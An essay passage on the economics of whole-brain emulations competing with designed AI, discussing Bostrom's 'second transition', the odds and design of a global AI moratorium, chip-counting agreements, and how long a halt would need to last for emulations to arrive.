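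Reserved work may also be too small to support an em era. Many rules let AI do the task and require only that a person check it. If a check takes one minute, an em at $156 an hour earns $2.60 for it. To earn 10 per cent of a $100 trillion world economy, ems would have to do nearly 4 trillion checks a year, or more than one a day for every person alive.

### The second transition

If ems came first, they would already hold jobs when designed AI arrived, and they might have a say in the rules. Bostrom calls this later arrival a second transition. Ems working near subsistence would have a strong motive to delay it, because competition from AI would raise the rent on their hardware, and many would stop running when they could no longer pay. If they ran faster than human brains, they would also have more subjective time to prepare.

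*Superintelligence 27* lists several of Bostrom's reasons to expect the second transition to go better than a direct jump from humans to designed AI. A new AI would have a smaller lead over minds that were already numerous and fast, so the change should be less explosive. Controlling an AI is probably easier for minds closer to it in ability. If ems were cleverer than living people, they might also manage the control problem better. The group that led in emulation could use its ems to extend that lead, then develop AI carefully without rivals close behind.

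On the other side, Bostrom argues that if ems brought change more slowly, people would have more time to react, but several competing powers would be more likely to survive, which he considers dangerous. The summary's author doubts that ems would arrive slowly, because emulation is unusually likely to advance abruptly. That seems right if an almost finished emulation is nearly worthless and a finished one can do the job of the person it copies.

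Holding back designed AI would be much harder for several powers than for one leader. Each would suspect the others of building it in secret, and fast ems would make secret work quicker. Ems would also disagree about a ban. An em that owned spare hardware would grow richer as AI pushed up rents, while one that rented could lose everything. The ems with the strongest motive to delay AI are therefore those with the least money and power.

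### What a halt to AI would have to look like

Since designed AI is now far ahead, ems would probably get a period of their own only if governments agreed to halt its development. Every country would have to stop improving systems that were cheaper and easier to improve than ems, then wait for laboratories to finish developing brain emulation. One rough estimate puts the chance that ems could help to make AI safe and that the world would also agree to such a halt at 1 per cent. The estimate multiplies a 10 per cent chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nothing else could provide more cheaply by a 10 per cent chance, given that, of a global moratorium. Both figures are guesses. The chance of a moratorium matters more for jobs, because a halt could give ems time to develop even if nobody wanted them as a safety measure.

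Milder limits on AI would not give ems enough time. Suppose a law made AI companies wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An experiment on learning rules may need that long just for one batch of cultured neurons to mature before it can start.

A law could instead cap how far AI may exceed human ability. Such a cap might greatly improve safety, but AI as capable as a person would still be legal and would cost far less than an emulation.

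An agreement that limited large data centres, rather than AI models themselves, could stop emulations from running at all. The thousands of chips that run one emulation could run AI instead, and inspectors who only counted chips couldn't tell the difference. To protect work for emulations, the agreement would have to let them use large computers and let inspectors examine what was running on those computers.

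How long a halt would have to last depends on how capable AI was when the halt began. If governments had frozen AI at its late-2026 level, Schons's dates imply a wait of roughly 20 to 70 years for the first human emulation. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting 20 years, its risk of collapse could be no more than about 3.4 per cent a year, and for 70 years, no more than about 1 per cent a year.

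If governments halted further AI development only once AI could do most of the scientific work, and let laboratories keep using it, building the first emulation might take only 7 to 20 months. But a halt with a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting a year. Spending $100 million on emulation beforehand might save only about a third of a month, which would raise the chance of finishing before the halt collapsed by less than one percentage point.

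The first em would also be too expensive for ordinary work, perhaps for another 15 years if chip prices halved every two years. A halt might make existing chips cheaper to rent by reducing demand, but it would also leave chipmakers with less money to develop better ones.

If AI development were frozen, AI would keep the jobs it already did. After a late halt, ems would compete with AI that was capable enough to finish the science of emulation and could presumably do most office work too. To keep that work for ems, governments would have to ban the use of existing AI for about 15 years, with living people doing the work until ems could replace them. An early halt would leave more work that AI couldn't do, but it would have to last for decades before ems existed to do that work.
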